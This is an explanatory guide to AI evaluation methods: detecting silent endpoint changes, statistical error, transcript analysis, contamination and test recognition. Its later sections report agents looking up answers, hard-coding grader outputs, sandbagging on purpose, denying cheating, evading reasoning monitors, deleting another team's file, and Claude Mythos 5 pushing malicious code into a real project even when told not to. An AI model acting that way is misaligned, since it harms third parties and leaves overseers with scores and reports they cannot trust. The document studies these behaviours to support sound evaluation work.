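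Thinking Machines Lab wrote code that always adds the numbers in the same order, and all 1,000 answers became identical. The code took 42 seconds instead of 26 on a separate speed test. Testers who run open models themselves can use this approach, but hosted endpoints don't guarantee identical answers, according to *GYROval* (2026). Anthropic warns in its documentation that results at temperature zero aren't fully deterministic.

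Rounding can also change a score. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested small open models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. With the usual 16-bit arithmetic, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the 2024 AIME mathematics exam had a standard deviation of 9 points across the 12 setups. The exam has only 30 questions, and this model writes long chains of reasoning in which an early difference can grow. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard deviation was about 1 point. With 32-bit arithmetic, the variation on AIME disappeared.

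A single run at temperature zero is therefore less repeatable than it looks. It also turns a 60% chance of the right one-word answer into a certain success and a 40% chance into a certain failure. *M-GATE* (2026) found that some reasoning models don't accept the setting. Yuan and colleagues recommend several runs at an ordinary temperature if the tester has the resources, and 32-bit arithmetic for anyone who relies on a single run at zero.

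### Detecting a change from one token

The simplest check is to ask the model its name, but this works only if its training or system prompt included the name. Statistical tests instead compare the model's answers with a trusted sample.

Gao and colleagues' test compares whole answers. The tester sends the same 25 prompts to a host and to a trusted copy of the model, ten times each, and measures the similarity of two answers by counting the positions where they have the same character or token. If $\bar k$ is the average similarity, the distance between the host and the reference is:

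$$\text{distance}=\bar k_{\text{host, host}}+\bar k_{\text{reference, reference}}-2\,\bar k_{\text{host, reference}}$$

The distance is near zero if the host's answers resemble the reference answers as much as the answers within each group resemble one another. In simulations with a 5% false alarm rate, the test detected a typical case of quantization or watermarking 77% of the time. In the summer of 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial Llama endpoints as different from the parameters Meta had published. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each check cost less than a dollar, but repeating it every hour would be expensive. *You've Changed* (2025) instead uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare text collected from an endpoint at different times.

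Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, reduced the cost by asking for a single token. Their prompt is the letter "x". Some endpoints return the logarithms of the probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest next tokens along with the answer. The tester collects several responses at two different times and averages the log probability of each token within each group. With $n$ tokens, and averages $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ for token $i$, the test statistic is:

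$$d=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

To test whether $d$ is larger than chance would produce, the tester shuffles all the responses into two random groups, recalculates $d$, and repeats this many times. If few of the shuffled values are as large as the original, the endpoint has probably changed.

One token is enough to detect a change because a model uses nearly all its parameters to calculate the first token's probabilities, so almost any change to the model shifts them. The probabilities also contain far more information than the token. Suppose a change lowers a token's probability from 60% to 55%. This would be hard to detect from ten sampled answers, but the log probability moves from −0.51 to −0.60 in every response, apart from small rounding fluctuations.

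To compare methods, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 slightly altered copies of five small open models. They measured how often a method gives an altered copy a higher value than an unaltered one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The costs are for hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices:

| Method | Accuracy | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions from MMLU | 0.878 | $332 |
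| Gao and colleagues' comparison of whole answers | 0.670 | $146 |

The uncertainty ranges of the first two methods overlap, so the main advantage of using log probabilities instead of the algebra questions is the lower price. The third method did worse here than in Gao and colleagues' own simulations because many of these changes were tiny, and some were just a single step of extra training.

Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They used a stricter rule than the shuffling test, flagging a change only if $d$ exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. A $d$ of 1.0 means token probabilities changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, at 7 of the 10 providers.

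Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be stable because their parameters are published. Open models also made up most of the sample. The seven providers that mainly host open models had 34 changes in 31.5 endpoint-years of observation, or 1.1 per endpoint per year. The other three providers, OpenAI, xAI and Azure, had 3 changes in 11.3 endpoint-years, or 0.3 per endpoint per year, and OpenAI had none on 19 endpoints. The difference is probably real, but it may have more to do with the hosts than with the models, since Fireworks alone had 9 changes.

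At the overall rate of 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, a tester who runs ten endpoints for a month has about an even chance that at least one will change during that time. The true number of changes is uncertain, because the strict rule must have missed small ones and no provider confirmed any that it detected. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. The method also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. On one Chutes endpoint, the tokens changed but their probabilities didn't, which suggests a superficial change to the tokenizer.

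Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter returned log probabilities. The method in the 2026 study that detected Together AI's switch works without them, using prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely. At temperature zero, rounding makes an unchanged model alternate between the two, while even a slightly altered model tends to settle on one. The researchers found such prompts by trying random tokens three times each and keeping those that gave more than one answer. This worked on 78% of 131 endpoints.

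In an experiment set up before that search, they watched 53 endpoints from an earlier selection for 23 days, usually sending each of five such prompts three times a day. Three responses to a prompt can agree by chance, just as three tosses of a fair coin all land the same way a quarter of the time, so they averaged over the prompts and required any change to last at least four days. They found eight lasting changes, including the Mistral switch. Checking every hour instead of every day would have cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year.

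A detected change doesn't always affect benchmark scores. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate relationship between their distance and differences in accuracy on a programming test ($R^2=0.39$). An alert in the middle of a run is therefore a reason to repeat some of the earlier items, and to discard the earlier results only if the scores have changed. A one-token test also can't detect many of the faults in Epoch AI's list. For example, an endpoint that cuts off answers after 20,000 tokens still returns the correct first token.

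### Testing every day with GardenBench

Running a small benchmark daily can catch faults that a one-token test misses. In GardenBench, from Cummins-Mburu and colleagues, models name birds from photographs, decode ciphers, solve logic puzzles and do other short tasks. A complete run costs about $50 and takes up to an hour. An answer counts only if it matches the expected text exactly.

The paper gives the number of tests as 105 in one place and 102 in another, while its table of 11 suites adds up to 107. The table's total drops to 102 without the five questions about the model itself. These include the model's name and today's date. A model without tools can't know the date unless its host supplies it.

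From August 17 to 31, 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 73% and GPT-5.5 averaged 72%, and which one scored higher changed from day to day. The paper concludes that performance "varies meaningfully day to day", but it reports at most one run per day and no estimate of random error. On 102 questions, a score of 72% has a standard error of up to 4.4 points. The daily variation should be smaller because the questions stay the same and a model gets many of them right or wrong every time. If a model had an even chance of getting each of a fifth of the questions right, and its results on the rest never varied, the standard deviation of its score would be 2.2 points.

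The gap between two unchanged models would then vary by about 3 to 6 points from day to day. If the true gap were 1 point, the weaker model would score higher on roughly 40% of days. The swaps between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 are therefore not evidence that either model changed.

The largest swings came from the two DeepSeek models, which took only the four text suites because they can't read images. These contain 35 questions, so a score of 85% has a standard error of up to 6 points. The smaller test alone would make their scores vary more.

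In a trial run, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell slightly from July 26 to July 27, two days before OpenAI announced its changes to the model. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues suggest that the two are connected. One slight fall could easily be due to chance, although the announcement shows that such changes to models do happen.

The paper's schedule is also unclear. It lists GPT-5.5 as running weekly, but that model's average of 9.63% on the nine questions about books corresponds to 13 correct answers out of 135, and 135 answers to nine questions means 15 runs in 15 days.

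To separate real changes from chance, a tester can run the benchmark several times on the same day. For single daily scores:

$$\text{variance between days}=\text{variance within a day}+\text{variance from real changes}$$

If scores from five runs on Monday vary as much as scores from five runs spread over Monday to Friday, there is no sign of change. The test detects faults better when it uses questions the model almost always gets right, because scores on those questions hardly vary by chance.

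Claude models often added reasoning when told to give only the answer, and the exact-match grader marked these responses wrong even when they contained the right answer. An update that made a model wordier would therefore lower its GardenBench score, even though the model could still do the tasks. The same problem was central to a dispute about GPT-4.

### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

In July 2023, *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple...* (Confino, 2023) reported that ChatGPT's success rate on one mathematical task had dropped from 98% to 2%. The article covered *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared OpenAI's snapshots from March and June of that year and seemed to confirm users' suspicions that the model was deteriorating. One task asked whether a number was prime, and in the first version of the paper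 all 500 numbers were prime.

AI as Normal Technology's newsletter reply, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, repeated the test with 500 composite numbers. The March snapshot of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime", and the June snapshot nearly always answered "composite". On a test made up entirely of primes, this change looks like a collapse in ability. The reply argued that neither snapshot could do the task, and that OpenAI's later training had changed the models' behaviour without reducing their abilities.

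Chen and colleagues' revised paper uses 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4 because the June snapshot did not follow the instruction to think step by step. That snapshot labeled 98.7% of the numbers composite.

The March score of 84% is consistent with the claim that GPT-4 was only guessing, because the two groups chose different composites. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from 1,000 to 20,000, where about two-thirds of composites are even or end in 5. A model that called those numbers composite and all others prime would score about 84%. The newsletter used only products of two primes above 30, so that shortcut wouldn't work. GPT-4 used the shortcut in Chen and colleagues' examples, though they judged its reasoning mostly sound on the eight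 numbers they checked by hand.

The evidence fits a change in behaviour better than a loss of mathematical ability, though either would have had much the same effect on a company whose product relied on the step-by-step answers. Because both snapshots had dated names, anyone could run the March version again, add the missing composite numbers to the test and find out what had happened. If the requests had used a name that pointed to the latest GPT-4, nobody could have separated the two versions afterwards.

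### When a model is retired

That check was possible only while OpenAI still offered both snapshots. In 2023, according to AI as Normal Technology, OpenAI kept them for only a few months. Once a developer withdraws a closed model, nobody outside the company can test it on a new benchmark, try a better prompt or settle a dispute about an old score. A low score caused by a fault at the host may then never be corrected.

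Redirecting the old name to a newer model is worse than returning an error, because the results look valid. Chauvin and colleagues (2026) suspect that two more hosts, Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, did this with DeepSeek-V3-0324, after Together AI's changelog recorded a similar switch.

Testers can prepare for a model's retirement by noting the retirement date when they first test it. Before that date, they can run the model and its successor on the current version of every important test in the same week, with extra repeats, and save the transcripts. They can then use these runs to compare later results with earlier ones. For open models, they can keep a copy of the parameters and the serving software, so that if an endpoint is withdrawn they can still run the model themselves, though less conveniently.

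### Checking an endpoint before a full run

Most of these checks take minutes and cost little compared with thousands of trials:

1. **Name.** Use a dated snapshot if there is one. Read the host's changelog and the developer's retirement notices, and make the harness stop if the model name in a reply differs from the one requested.
2. **Route.** If requests go through an intermediary such as OpenRouter, choose one host and switch off automatic transfers to others. Save the host's name with each result.
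3. **Hidden text.** Send a single letter and look at the number of input tokens on the bill. The 2026 study by Chauvin and colleagues excluded endpoints that counted more than 10. A high count can mean that the host has added a system prompt.
4. **Length.** Ask for an answer close to the advertised token limit and check that all of it arrives.
5. **Reasoning.** Run 20 hard items at the lowest and highest effort. If the number of reasoning tokens is about the same, the setting probably isn't reaching the model.
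6. **Load.** Send 100 requests at the speed planned for the full run, and count errors, empty answers and timeouts.
7. **Known score.** Run a public benchmark several times and compare the average with the developer's figure or a trusted host's, using the same protocol.
8. **Identity.** For an open model, compare 250 answers with 250 from a trusted copy, using Gao and colleagues' test. Passing doesn't prove that the models are identical, only that the test found no difference on those prompts.
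9. **Fingerprint.** Save a sample of log probabilities, or of answers to nearly tied prompts. Repeat the measurement every hour during the run and once at the end.

If the fingerprint changes during the run, the evaluator can pause and repeat about 50 items from before the change, several times each. If the old and new results agree within random error, the run can continue, with the date noted. If they don't, the run needs to start again, because an average over both periods would describe neither version of the model.

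## Reading transcripts to see whether a score means the same for each model

Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo score about the same on the airline tasks in tau-bench. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examined transcripts from 13 tasks and found that GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to break the airline's policy when a customer kept pressing it to. A company that compared only the two scores would miss this difference.

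Two models can also reach the same score by different routes. One solves the tasks, while another finds some answers online and refuses other tasks it could have done. Kirgis and colleagues collected cases in which a score misrepresented a model's ability:

| What happened | Effect on the score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model found the answer | Too high | Agents found solutions to hacking challenges in blog posts |
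| The model satisfied the grader without doing the task | Too high | Agents wrote the expected outputs directly into their code |
| The model refused or quietly stopped trying | Too low | AISI underestimated models' hacking ability because of refusals |
| The model held back on purpose | Too low | OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should miss science questions because a high score would count against it |
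| The grader rejected correct work | Too low | A scoring fault in HCAST, a set of agent tasks, lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's result by 16% |

These problems rarely affect all models equally. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 tended to give up early on difficult tasks. Gemini relied heavily on web search and sometimes replaced a correct first answer with wrong information it found online.

### Sampling, labelling and checking

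Nobody can read hundreds of thousands of transcripts, so testers read a sample and have a language model label the rest. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, describe how to do this. The group includes staff from AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI. Their example began with unexpectedly low scores on hacking challenges, including the 40 in a benchmark called Cybench. In outline, the work goes as follows:

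1. **Collect complete transcripts.** They need the full instructions, the tools' responses, any errors and the grade. Without the instructions, nobody can tell whether an agent broke a rule.
2. **Read a sample.** Besides a random selection, it should include successes that took suspiciously few steps, trials that hit a limit, and cases where a model solved a hard task but failed an easy one. For a comparison, testers should read passes and failures from every model.
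3. **Define categories.** Dubois and colleagues first searched for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry". This missed many refusals because models word them differently, especially across generations. They then defined four categories: no refusal, partial refusal (the agent objects but makes real progress), indirect refusal (it avoids the task without saying so) and critical refusal (it never attempts the task).
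4. **Have a model apply the labels.** It should explain each label and cite the relevant messages. The instructions must make clear that its job is to label, because some labelling models carried on with the hacking task instead.
5. **Compare the labels with human judgements.** The transcripts for this check should be ones that nobody used to write the category definitions. They should include some that the model didn't flag, or its misses will go unnoticed.
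6. **Correct the scores or rerun the tasks.** Faulty tasks and graders call for the same regrading and reruns as any other correction to a benchmark. Other findings need different remedies:

| Finding | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The agent found the answer instead of working it out | Block the route and rerun the task on every model |
| The model refused | Report refusals separately, or rerun without safeguards if the aim is to measure ability |
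| The model recognised the test | Report how often, and try a more realistic version |

Every correction has to apply to every model. A developer who reads only its own model's failures will find tasks where the grader was unfair to that model, and fixing those alone will raise the model's score relative to the others.

Even automatic labelling is expensive for very large collections. When Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for unauthorised access to real systems, it first scanned for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. This left 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review, but Claude would not have seen any case that the scan missed.

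### How accurate the labels are

The table gives kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, wherever it can be calculated from the published figures. The tau-bench values are calculated from Kirgis and colleagues' counts.

| Judgement | Labels compared | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of refusal (400 transcripts) | A language model and one researcher | 99.0% | Not given |
| Whether a tau-bench task is flawed (50 tasks) | GPT-5 and Kirgis and colleagues | 72% | 0.44 |
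| Same | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kirgis and colleagues | 80% | 0.60 |
| Same | A team at Amazon and Kirgis and colleagues | 82% | 0.64 |
| Why an agent failed (200 transcripts) | Two people | Not given | 0.66 |
| Same | Gemini 3.1 Pro and the human labels | Not given | 0.51 |

The refusal labels look almost perfect, but refusals are fairly easy to recognise, and a single researcher provided all the human labels. Dubois and colleagues also changed their definition of indirect refusal after reviewing the results. They advise repeating the check whenever the labelling model changes, but they name both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 as the model they checked.

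Deciding whether a task is flawed is harder, even for people. The Amazon team agreed with Kirgis and colleagues only slightly more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. GPT-5 flagged 23 of the 25 tasks that Kirgis and colleagues considered flawed, but also 12 of the 25 they considered sound. It is therefore useful as a first filter but unreliable for estimating how many tasks are flawed, since it would have put the share at 70% instead of 50%.

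A labelling model can also create a difference between two models that behave identically. If a share $p$ of transcripts contain cheating, and the labeller catches a share $r$ of those but wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, then:

$$\text{reported rate}=r\,p+f\,(1-p)$$

Suppose two models both cheat in 2% of trials and the labeller catches 90% of the cases. If it wrongly flags 1% of the first model's honest trials and 5% of the second's, the reported rates are 2.8% and 6.7%. The labeller might wrongly flag one model more often because that model has a more unusual style, or because labelling models sometimes favour their own answers or those of similar models. Shi and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to label 6,028 failed trials by three models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro itself. As with graders, testers therefore need to check the labels against human judgements for each model.

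The share of cases a labeller catches can also vary between models. In some of its sabotage tests, AISI looked for trials in which a model reasoned about sabotage but presented its work as harmless. Claude Mythos Preview did this in 65% of the cases where it continued sabotage that was already under way, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A labeller given only the final reports would miss a much larger share of Mythos Preview's sabotage than of the other two models'.

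### Looked-up answers and other shortcuts

Kapoor and colleagues found that some agents searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face, where people share datasets, and copied the answers. In the transcripts, they also found leaked data in a tau-bench scaffold that gives the agent worked examples. The leak invalidated the results, so they dropped the scaffold from their analysis, even though they had already spent a significant amount on those runs.

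CAISI searched its own past evaluations for solutions the models had looked up and for answers that passed the grader without solving the task. Successful cheating was fairly rare. Of the models it tested on Cybench, only GPT-5 (three times) and o3 (once) solved a challenge by finding a published solution. On 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, o3 passed two by reading a newer version of the code, and o4-mini passed five with changes that didn't properly fix the fault. These cases raised o3's score by 0.4 percentage points and o4-mini's by 1.

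Shortcuts matter more on small benchmarks. CAISI's version of CVE-Bench has 15 tasks, in which agents must attack a server through a particular security flaw. Several models passed tasks without using the flaw. GPT-4o, for example, sent endless random data to a server until the server stopped responding. Passing one task this way on every attempt raises a model's score by almost 7 percentage points.

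Models try to cheat much more often than they succeed. All 14 models in one of CAISI's comparisons tried to guess the secret text that proves a Cybench challenge is solved, and none guessed correctly. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that all five models in its hacking tests tried to cheat. According to the Chinese news site Ifeng, the rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which tried to cheat in 67 of 475 trials. With 475 trials each, the difference between these two is about three times its standard error, but the 1.5-point gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol could easily be chance. AISI saw no clear relationship between cheating and ability, and suspects that training methods matter more.

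Asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable. The models in AISI's study didn't consistently admit to it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. Claude Opus 4.7 decides for itself how much to reason before each action, and it rarely wrote any reasoning for the actions where it cheated. So AISI has people review transcripts before it publishes a score.

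The widest range of cheating rates comes from *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Gray Swan tested 20 models on the same 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each model cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0% of runs, so a model's developer is a poor predictor of its rate.

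Each scenario is worth 4 points, so two scenarios in which Gemini 4 Neon always cheated could explain its gap with GPT-6.2 Astra, but an effect that small could not explain the 62.8% figure. Researchers can't use Gray Swan's figures to correct scores on other benchmarks, because its definition of cheating includes actions that no ordinary grader would reward. For example, in one scenario, an agent asked to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was still using.

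When a model passes a task by using a shortcut, the tester doesn't know whether it could have passed without it. The model's score may be too low if the trial counts as a failure and too high if it counts as a success. The tester can find out by rerunning the task with the shortcut blocked, or publish both scores if that isn't possible.

### Broken tasks

Kirgis and colleagues judged half of tau-bench's 50 airline tasks to be flawed. In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. They measured how often each of 13 agents would pass a task five times in a row. Dropping the flawed tasks raised the average from 20.8% to 40.0%, so the agents averaged only 1.6% on the flawed tasks.

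Tasks that no model can pass shrink the differences between models. If half of a benchmark's tasks are impossible, a 20-point lead on the other half becomes a 10-point lead overall. Flawed tasks can even penalise the better model, for example when it follows a policy that the answer key contradicts. Kirgis and colleagues treated a task as suspicious if more capable models failed it more often than less capable ones.

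Their corrected average may be too high because their method finds errors that lower scores but not errors that let wrong answers pass. They began with tasks that almost every agent failed and used models to label only failed trials.

The hardest tasks need the most scrutiny because they separate the best models. Shi and colleagues started with 6,627 tasks and kept the 1,311 that three leading models passed in at most a third of trials. A language model reduced these to 307 by removing tasks that seemed badly specified or difficult for the wrong reasons, and fourteen people reviewed the rest. About a third of the candidates were broken. In CRustBench, for example, where agents translate programs into Rust, the grader rejects correct translations unless they connect the parts in one particular way. Because the candidates were all very difficult tasks, the one-third figure does not apply to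 benchmarks as a whole.

### Test items in the training data

Contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data, tends to favour newer models. A benchmark published in January 2025 can't have influenced a model whose training data ends in 2024, but a model trained a year later may have the items, their answers and discussions of them in its training data. If a model can solve 70% of items without memorisation and has memorised the answers to a random 10%, it scores 73%. A tester comparing it with an older model of equal ability would see a 3-point gain that comes only from memorisation.

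Blocking the internet prevents an agent from looking up answers, but not from remembering them. To check for memorised answers, a tester can write new items of the same kind and give both sets to an old and a new model:

$$\text{excess}=\big[S_{\text{new}}(\text{public})-S_{\text{new}}(\text{fresh})\big]-\big[S_{\text{old}}(\text{public})-S_{\text{old}}(\text{fresh})\big]$$

If the fresh items are simply harder, both models should lose about the same amount. If the new model loses more, contamination is a likely cause. This check needs many items. With 200 public and 200 fresh items and scores around 70%, the difference between the two models' losses has a standard error of up to 6.5 points, far too large to detect a 3-point effect.

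Gray Swan avoids contamination by keeping its items private, but this means outsiders can't look for broken tasks, which the Harbor audit showed to be common among difficult ones. The items also must be sent to the company that hosts each model, so they are never completely secret. Publishing transcripts for others to inspect is risky because they contain the items too. Kirgis and colleagues suggest anonymising transcripts and giving independent testers controlled access.

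Writing fresh items for each round allows testers to publish the old ones, but it is expensive and introduces new errors. The new items may also be easier or harder than the old ones, so testers have to run earlier models on them too, which is impossible once a developer has withdrawn a model. Fresh items also don't prevent cheating during the test. CAISI points out that an agent with internet access can find a published solution even if the benchmark is newer than the model.

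### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better during it than in ordinary use. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was under evaluation. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tracker. Better training may be the reason, but we can't rule out from the rate alone that the model recognised the scenarios.

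The most detailed evidence comes from *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's study of the July 2026 incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. Nine of the 43 runs included unsanctioned actions, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). For the AISI study, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the most serious run and then built a broader test.

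When a transcript grows too long, the scaffold summarizes the agent's earlier work. For the replay, they took Mythos 5's summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code, edited it, and let several models continue from there. A simulator with no internet access supplied the tools' responses.

The edits added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 pieces included. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, the model attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

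Mythos 5 often wrote that the maintainer was simulated, but the replay suggests that this wasn't the main reason for the attack. Evidence that the maintainer was real changed Mythos 5's answers but not its actions. Someone reading only the original transcript might have taken the claim of simulation as the reason.

In the replay, Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also often attacked after the same kind of edits, while Opus 5.5 never attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues think Opus 5.5 may have held back partly because it suspected that its behaviour was being tested.

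The broader test used 100 simulated hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed. It measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in its reasoning for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
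| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 might attack more often if attacking were easier. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 almost never attacked here, but in the replay they often continued an attack that was already under way. Their low rates here therefore don't show that they would abandon an attack they had begun.

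Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less, but they were also far more likely to raise the possibility that their behaviour was being tested. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of its runs. AISI can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test. Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

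Suspicion can also raise the rate of bad behaviour, because a model that believes its surroundings are fake may see no harm in an attack. GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of runs that its tools' responses were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also attacked more often, and might have acted differently on the real internet. Testers should therefore record separately whether a model suspects that its environment is simulated and whether it suspects that someone is testing its behaviour.

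### Separating better behaviour from better recognition

A simple calculation shows how much recognition would be needed to explain the improvement by itself. If a model recognises the test in a share $w$ of runs, then:

$$\text{attack rate}=(1-w)\,a_{\text{unaware}}+w\,a_{\text{aware}}$$

Suppose Mythos 5.1 attacks as often as Mythos 5 (60%) when it doesn't recognise the test, and never when it does. To bring its overall rate down to 0.3%, it would have to recognise the test in 99.5% of runs. On the same assumption, Opus 5, which has a rate of 1%, would have to recognise it in 98.3% of runs. Recognition alone plausibly explains these low rates only if the models recognise the test in almost every run. That is possible, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

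Recognising a test doesn't always prevent an attack, either. When AISI asked Mythos 5 afterwards about the purpose of the exercise, it identified a test of its behaviour 45% of the time. It attacked in 60% of runs, so if both figures describe the same runs, it must have done both in some of them. The question itself may have prompted the answer, though, so Mythos 5 may not have recognised the test during the task.

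Some experiments could separate the explanations better:

- **Tell the older model.** AISI could add a sentence to Mythos 5's summary stating that the exercise tests its behaviour. If attacks fell from 60% to almost none, recognition would be enough to produce the improvement. If they stayed common, the newer models must differ in some other way.
- **Make the test harder to recognise.** Testers could build scenarios from records of real work until old and new models suspect a test equally rarely. A remaining difference in attack rates would then be better evidence of improved behaviour.
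- **Look at ordinary use.** A developer could compare how often each version oversteps its instructions in real work. Such cases are rare, and customers may give the versions different tasks, so this would need a large number of transcripts and careful matching.

Comparing only the runs in which no model mentions a test takes less work but is less convincing. Those runs may be the ones where the model never got close to an attack, and the models may have detected signs of a test without mentioning them.

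Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful actions as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the environment as simulated, because some models also describe real use that way. A low attack rate, however, is weaker evidence of safety if the model usually recognises the test, so testers should publish the attack rate together with how often the model recognises the test.

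## Choosing how many items and repeats to pay for

A model that answers 77% of GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions correctly might score from about 71% to 83% on an unlimited supply of similar questions. A tester can narrow that range by adding questions or running more trials of each one, but this leaves less money for testing other models.

### One score and the gap between two

The range follows from the standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the score on that unlimited supply. If a model answers $n$ items once each and gets a share $p$ right:

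$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.77\times 0.23}{198}}=0.030$$

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, here about 6 points. The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. For example, MiMo V2.5 Pro passed 2 of the 82 tasks in Harbor-Index, and the formula gives an impossible interval of −1% to 6%. Chandrahas's *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing test results, includes the Wilson interval, which runs from 0.7% to 8.5% for the same result.

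Now suppose that two models both score around 77%. If they answered different questions, their standard errors combine as in Harbor's parity experiments. The gap then has a standard error of 4.2 points and would have to reach about 8 points to be significant at the 5% level. If the models answered the same questions, the tester can compare them question by question. With a correlation of $r$ between their results:

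$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2+\text{SE}_B^2-2r\,\text{SE}_A\text{SE}_B}$$

At $r=0.5$ this is 3.0 points, so a gap of about 6 is enough. Pairing helps because questions that both models get right or both get wrong cancel out. Two independent models would disagree on about 70 of the 198 questions, but these two disagree on about 36. If model A alone solves 24 of those 36 and model B alone solves 12, A leads by 6 points.

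A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired error on the gap between two scores is usually about as large as the error on one score. For two equally good models, that implies a correlation of 0.5. A reader who has only two published scores from the same items can therefore estimate the error on the gap from either score.

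If A's true lead is exactly 6 points, the measured lead will fall short of the 6-point threshold about half the time, so the test won't reliably detect it. For the test to detect a true lead 80% of the time, that lead must be 2.8 standard errors, or 8.4 points. A measured lead below the threshold doesn't show that two models are equal, since a measured lead of 2 points, for example, has an interval from −4 to 8.

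### What repeats can reduce

Scores vary partly because some items are harder than others and partly because a model can answer the same item differently each time. With $K$ trials per item:

$$\text{SE}^2=\frac{V_{\text{items}}+V_{\text{answers}}/K}{n}$$

$V_{\text{items}}$ is the variance in a model's chance of success from one item to another, and $V_{\text{answers}}$ is the average variance among its answers to the same item. More repeats reduce only the second term, while more items reduce both. The formula also works for a paired gap if each variance is calculated for the difference between the two models.

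Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies it to two hypothetical models on a 198-item test. After correcting an error in the calculation, the smallest gap the test can detect 80% of the time is 12.9 points with 1 trial per item and 6.8 points with 10. The paper gives 13.2 and 7.5 points because it assumes that a correlation of 0.5 cuts the variance from items by a third, but by Miller's own formula it halves it.

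In comparisons between models, most of the error usually comes from the answers. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Wang found that the error from items was typically less than half the error from answers. If it is exactly half for the two models on GPQA-Diamond, repeats have this effect:

| Trials per item | Standard error of the gap | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 points | 5.9 points |
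| 2 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
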